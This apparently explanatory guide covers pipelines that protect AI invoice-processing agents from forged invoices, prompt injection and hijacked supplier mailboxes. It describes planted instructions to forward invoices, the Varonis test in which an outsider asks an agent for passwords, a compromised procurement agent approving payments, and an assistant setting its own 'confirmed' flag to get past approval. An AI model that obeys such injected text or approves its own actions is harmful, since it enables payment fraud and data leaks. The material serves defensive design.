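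Labels can help here if the employee sees them. The screen might show the new account number, labeled "from an unverified PDF", next to the number on record, with ordinary software filling in both. Kim and colleagues' alerts similarly give the source of each value, but they note that users may lack the knowledge to judge an alert or may approve it for convenience. Their system still produced 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo, compared with 4.11 when asking about every tool call. A company can also make a rule that nobody changes bank details based only on a summary, but it depends on employees following it.

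### Genuine and forged invoices get the same label

Data flow tracking does not detect forgeries. If the supplier really has changed banks, its PDF is untrusted for the same reason as the impostor's, and the software blocks both payments. A blocked payment is therefore not evidence of fraud, and many blocked payments may only mean that many suppliers have sent new details.

For the same reason, the method works against forgeries that no inspector can recognise. The rule about the payee depends on where the account number came from, so even a perfect imitation of the supplier's invoice doesn't get the thief paid. However, an honest supplier that changes its account number has to wait for payment until somebody confirms the new number with it.

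By confirming the account number, a person changes its label from untrusted to trusted, and the software cannot check whether the person was right. If an employee calls the phone number printed on the false invoice and the thief answers, the thief's account enters the supplier record as a trusted value, and every later payment to it satisfies the rules.

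## Combining sender checks and content inspection in one pipeline

Trust labels can keep an unconfirmed account number out of the payment tool. But they work only if software has recorded where the number came from, and they stop helping once an employee confirms the number with the wrong person. A company therefore needs to run its checks in a fixed order and decide beforehand what the agent may do if a check fails or returns no result.

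The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), released jointly with CISA and partner agencies in May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. Under that advice, an accounts agent could read an invoice and prepare the payment, but a person would release the money.

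### The steps in order

| Step | Input | Output | If it fails or gives no clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the original | The email as the mail server received it | A read-only copy, its hash and the server's authentication results | Record the missing evidence and treat the sender as unverified |
| 2. Authenticate the sender and the file | The preserved copy and the supplier record | The domain that passed and the signer of the PDF, if any | Continue, with the sender marked unverified |
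| 3. Parse in isolation | A copy of the PDF | Extracted text and an image of each page | Quarantine the file and ask the supplier for another copy |
| 4. Inspect | The file, its text and the page images | Clean or flagged, with the reason | Quarantine the file, even if the inspection was only incomplete |
| 5. Attach trust labels | The text and all earlier results | Each value with its origin and the sender's status | Give the value the lowest label |
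| 6. Check authority | The proposed action, the labels and the company's rules | Allow, refuse or confirm first | Refuse, and tell an employee |
| 7. Confirm, where the rules require it | The value in doubt and a contact from the supplier record | Confirmed or denied, with the name of the person who called | Keep the old value and hold any payment that depends on the new one |
| 8. Act and log | The exact action allowed | The completed action and a log entry | Stop if the log is unavailable; ask the bank before retrying a payment |

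The company saves the original first because later steps can destroy evidence, such as a PDF's signature or the email headers that hold the authentication results. If an employee has already put the invoice in a shared folder, the software should record that the evidence of how it arrived is missing, instead of treating the file as if it came from the employee.

Ordinary code authenticates the sender because a language model can misread even a correct sender field. The code should report what passed, such as a domain or a signing key. In this pipeline, a sender counts as verified only if that domain or key also matches the supplier record. Checking a PDF signature requires reading the file's structure, so the signature checker should run in isolation too.

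A failed authentication and an incomplete inspection call for different responses. The agent can still read a document from an unverified sender, with tighter limits on what it does next. But if the scanner could not open the file, nobody knows whether the agent can read it safely. Criminals password-protect attachments to exploit software that treats uninspected files as clean.

The authority check has to run each time the agent proposes an action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves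 payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything.

The agencies recommend separate roles for reading and acting, and logs that agents cannot write to. For the invoice, software outside the agent would log the original's hash, the result of every check, the rule that allowed the action and the name of anyone who confirmed it. The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions. This can catch one model's random mistake, but if all the agents read the same forged PDF, their agreement adds no evidence about who owns the account.

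### Separate conditions or a combined score

A company can combine the results of its checks in two ways, both described in NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide to controlling access inside organisations. A criteria-based decision grants a request only if it meets every condition. A score-based decision adds up weighted values and grants the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

Let *I*, *C* and *A* be the software's confidence, from 0 to 1, in the sender's identity, the safety of the content and the sender's authority. With separate conditions, the software allows an action *a* only if

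*I* ≥ *t_I(a)*, *C* ≥ *t_C(a)* and *A* ≥ *t_A(a)*.

Each threshold *t* depends on the action. Filing an invoice might require only safe content, while paying it might require an identity of at least 0.9, content of at least 0.95 and full authority. A company that used a score instead might pay whenever

0.3*I* + 0.4*C* + 0.3*A* ≥ 0.7.

The values below are invented.

| Invoice | Identity | Content | Authority | Score | Decision by score | Decision by separate conditions |
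|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from a verified supplier | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.97 | Pay | Pay |
| From an impostor, before inspection | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.56 | Hold | Hold |
| From an impostor, after a clean scan | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.76 | Pay | Hold |
| From a verified supplier, with a probable injection | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.73 | Pay | Hold |

The clean scan raises the impostor's score from 0.56 to 0.76, enough for payment, although it adds no information about the sender. Likewise, the supplier's verified identity offsets a file that probably contains an injection. The impostor also receives the full authority score because the software looked up the rights of the supplier named on the invoice. Authority should count only after the software has authenticated the party that holds it.

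Raising the threshold to 0.8 would stop both bad invoices in the table, but not every bad invoice. If the sender's identity were no better than a coin toss, at 0.5, an invoice with perfect marks for content and authority would still score 0.85. In general, an invoice that narrowly fails one check can score almost

1 − *w*(1 − *t*),

where *w* is the weight of that check and *t* its threshold. This comes to 0.97 for identity and 0.98 for content. To exclude all such invoices, the company would have to set the threshold at 0.98, and the genuine invoice would then fail.

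NIST considers that a score that accounts for recent behaviour can adapt faster than fixed rules that administrators edit by hand. Its example is a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. The employee is allowed to make each request, so a system that judges every request separately may miss the change.

A score makes most sense when all the evidence bears on one question. The sending domain, the signature and the supplier's past habits all help show whether the supplier sent the email, so software can reasonably combine them into one identity score. A clean scan does not belong in that score, because genuine invoices and forgeries in which only the bank account is false pass inspection equally often. Software can also use unusual behaviour to trigger an extra check, such as a call about an invoice three times the normal size,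 without using normal behaviour as a reason to skip one.

### Four results for the same invoice

The table below applies separate conditions to the PDF that gives a new bank account. "Pay" means that the agent prepares a payment and a person releases it. In every row, the payment is allowed only if the purchase order and delivery note show that the company owes the money.

| Sender and content | Read the invoice | Pay into the account on record | Reply to the sender | Use the new account |
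|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, clean | Yes | Yes, up to a small margin above the purchase order | Yes, about this supplier's invoices | Only after a call to the supplier |
| Unverified, clean | Yes, with every value marked unverified | Yes, but only the purchase order's amount | Standard acknowledgement only | Only after a call that also confirms the supplier sent the invoice |
| Verified, flagged | No; an employee reviews a safe copy | Yes, using company records alone | No; an employee calls the supplier | Only after the review and a call |
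| Unverified, flagged | No; the file stays in quarantine | Yes, using company records alone | No | No; an employee calls the supplier and asks for a new invoice if it sent one |

Both clean invoices need a call about the new account, whether or not the sender is verified, because authentication cannot show who is using the supplier's mailbox. Verification matters more for the other actions. If the sender is verified, the agent can tell the supplier when the company will pay its invoice and can accept a small freight charge that was not in the purchase order. An intruder who has taken over the mailbox may learn a payment date, but any overpayment goes to the real supplier, which can return it.

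When a verified supplier's file is flagged, the detector may be wrong, somebody may have planted text in the supplier's invoice template, or an intruder may have sent the file. The company can't tell which from the supplier's good record, so an employee has to check. Meanwhile, the company can pay what it owes into the account on record, since that payment uses nothing from the flagged file. If the supplier has closed that account, the payment will probably fail and come back, which is inconvenient but much cheaper than paying a thief.

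### Calling the supplier

The FBI's complaint centre, IC3 (2024), recommended using a second channel or two-factor authentication to verify requests to change account information. The second channel has to be independent of the email. CommBank's *How to better avoid business email scams that look alarmingly real* (2025) advises calling a trusted contact on a number already on file, rather than relying on contact details in the email or invoice.

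Advice differs on where else the number may come from. The Australian Banking Association's *Keep your business safe* (2021) allows a number from the company's own records or the supplier's website, but J.P. Morgan warns that criminals can create fake websites and search results. For an existing supplier, the stored number is the better choice. If there is no stored number, an employee can still use a website whose address comes from a contract or an official register, not from a search or the suspicious email.

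A stored phone number is useful only if an impostor could not have changed it. A thief might send a new phone number for the supplier's billing department in March, then a false bank account number in May. The employee would follow the rule, call the number on record and reach the thief. Changes to phone numbers, email domains and signing certificates in the supplier record therefore need the same confirmation as a change of bank account, using the old contact details.

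The call also works better if the employee asks the supplier to read out its account number, because a busy clerk who is read a number and asked "is that right?" may agree without checking. If the supplier denies having sent the notice, the employee should warn it that somebody may have access to its mailbox, because other customers may have received the same invoice.

MOREnet's *Verify Before Trust*, written for financial staff, also calls for a second employee to review any change to a payment account and for staff to document the verification every time. When an agent is involved, ordinary software should also show the second employee the record of the call.

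### The hijacked mailbox and the first-time supplier

An intruder in the supplier's mailbox produces the most favourable result in the table, a verified sender with clean content. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) describes how such intruders find genuine invoices in a vendor's mailbox, change the bank and contact details, and send them to customers from the same email account. *Beware business email compromise scams*, from Western Australia's Small Business Development Corporation, recommends calling even a regular supplier if an invoice shows a different bank account, because the supplier's mailbox may have been compromised.

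The intruder has changed the contact details too, so only a call to the number on record is likely to expose the false account. A company that skipped the call for verified senders would lose this protection in a case where the other steps in the pipeline would probably miss the false account.

The company has no domain, certificate or phone number on file to check a first-time supplier against. The supplier's email may pass DMARC, but that shows only that the sender controls a domain the company has never seen. Under the rules in the table, the supplier is unverified. The agent can extract the fields and draft a new supplier record, but it cannot pay because no account is on record.

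The company can first ask its own staff whether anyone ordered the goods. Whoever ordered them probably knows how to reach the seller. If nobody ordered anything, the company owes nothing, whoever sent the invoice. The Australian Banking Association suggests asking new suppliers directly for a BPAY biller code or a PayID, or asking to use e-invoicing. A PayID links an identifier, such as a business number, to a bank account, and the bank shows the payer the registered name before the money moves. This can reveal that a payment is going to the wrong party, but a dishonest supplier can register a PayID in its own name. A delivery note or a small first order gives better evidence of whether the supplier will deliver.

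### Should a verified sender get more access?

Designers disagree about whether a sender's verified status should affect what an agent can do. One approach applies the same rules to all outside content. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Barracuda recommends companies always treat external content as data and keep it separate from instructions. The phishing email from a public-sector domain shows why, because a system that relaxed its rules for reputable senders might have done so for that email.

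Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail tool for AI assistants that follows this approach. In its middle setting, the assistant can file and draft emails but has no tool for sending them, so nothing written in an email can make it send one. In the full setting, the tool blocks mail to any address that has appeared only in an email's body or attachment. This stops a hidden instruction to forward invoices to a thief's address. However, the tool allows replies to any address in a "From" or "Reply-To" header, including a stranger's. In the Varonis test, "Dan" wrote from an outside Gmail account to ask for passwords, and this rule alone would have let the agent send them to that account.

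Varonis takes the other approach and recommends limiting the data an agent can query according to who or what triggered the task. For example, an email from a verified colleague, an email from an outside sender, and an internal chat message from the agent's own user have different trust levels. An agent handling unverified outside email should not be able to search all of a company's documents and customer records. With such limits, the agent that received "Dan's" email could not have found the passwords.

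Varonis makes three other recommendations:

- Treat the agent's instruction file as a security control, with enforced rules and a record of every change. In its tests, added warnings about email helped in lower-stakes scenarios but did not fully protect passwords.
- Stop the agent from starting correspondence with new addresses, or require a person's approval first. Otherwise a hijacked agent could send phishing emails to colleagues from a trusted company account.
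- Require approval before the agent forwards passwords, sends data outside the company or acts on a financial request.

David C describes a stricter version of the idea, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier cannot make payments from the buyer's bank account, so an agent reading the supplier's invoice would not have the payment tool. A separate program, or an agent that never reads the invoice, would have to prepare the payment from the company's records.

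| Situation | Same rules for all outside content | Access depends on the sender |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for customer data | The agent is safe only if it refuses everyone outside | The agent cannot reach the data |
| A verified supplier asks when its invoice is due | The agent refuses or asks an employee | The agent can answer |
| An intruder writes from the supplier's mailbox | The hijacked account brings no advantage | The intruder gets the supplier's access |
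| A colleague forwards a stranger's PDF with a hidden instruction | The PDF cannot authorise any action | The stranger's text may get the colleague's access |

The last case depends on whose status the software uses. If it uses the status of the least trusted person known to have written part of the material, the stranger's text is not trusted any more when a colleague forwards it. David C's wording refers to the party the information comes from, so it fits this rule better than a rule based on the sender.

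A company can combine the two approaches by treating every outside document as untrusted data, so that no document can authorise an action, and then using the sender's status to limit which records the agent can read while it works on the request. Payments and changes to bank details would still need to be verified against the company's own records or by a call. Varonis's recommendations already partly take this approach, because they require approval for financial requests even from verified senders.

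Designers still disagree about whether to allow exceptions. One who wants none would not let the agent tell even a verified supplier when its invoice is due, because an intruder might be asking. The convenience probably justifies the risk of sharing a payment date, but it does not justify the risk of sharing a list of all the company's customers.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that agents should consider how far to trust data sources when they make decisions. But the model should not enforce the distinction between sources itself, because Varonis's strict instructions failed. David C likewise favours safeguards that constrain the system's actions without relying on a language model.

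### Delay, rejected mail and approval fatigue

Every added condition stops some genuine invoices. In the earlier examples, 2% of 9,800 genuine invoices failed DMARC and the detector flagged 1%. If these errors are independent, about 292 genuine invoices, or 3%, fail at least one check. Rejecting all of them would annoy many suppliers. Under the rules in the table, failing DMARC has little effect on the 196 invoices, because the agent can still read the unflagged ones and prepare payments from the company's records. The 98 flagged invoices have to wait for an employee.

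NIST warns that organisations may deny legitimate requests when they first introduce such rules, and expects a period of adjustment. A company could run the pipeline for a month with the agent only recording what it would have done, and correct the supplier records before the pipeline starts holding real invoices.

Calls take time as well. Suppose 1% of the genuine invoices and all 200 forged ones announce a new account. Employees would then make 298 calls, which take about 50 hours at ten minutes each. IC3 (2026) received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, and Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* puts the losses at $3.046 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. A few very large frauds may raise the average, and the category includes more than false invoices, but preventing one loss of that size would pay for far more than 50 hours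 of calls.

People stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 invoices are forged, and that all the forgeries and 1% of the genuine invoices give a new account. An employee who approves every payment sees one forgery in every 1,000 requests. An employee who is asked only about new accounts sees about 110 requests, one in 11 of them forged, and so has much more reason to pay attention.

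This conflicts somewhat with the agencies' advice, because a company that treats every payment as high-impact has to ask a person to approve each one. The agencies also advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so a company might let the agent release small payments to long-standing accounts and keep human approval for large ones. That would still go beyond the low-risk tasks that the agencies recommend for agents. Varonis says its approvals add a small amount of friction, but gives no measurements.

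An approval must also come from a person. In the mail tool that Considus describes, the assistant must show the user an email's recipient, subject and text, then set a "confirmed" value before the tool will send it. The developer calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a manipulated assistant could set the value without the user's approval. For payments, the approval screen should send its result straight to the payment software, so that the agent cannot supply the approval itself.

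Waiting for a call can delay a genuine payment over a weekend, and suppliers may charge for late payment. The call is still important when an invoice is urgent, because an impostor can mark any invoice urgent, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists urgent payment requests among the warning signs of fraud. If the company needs a faster route, it can store a second contact for each important supplier in advance, such as an account manager's mobile number.
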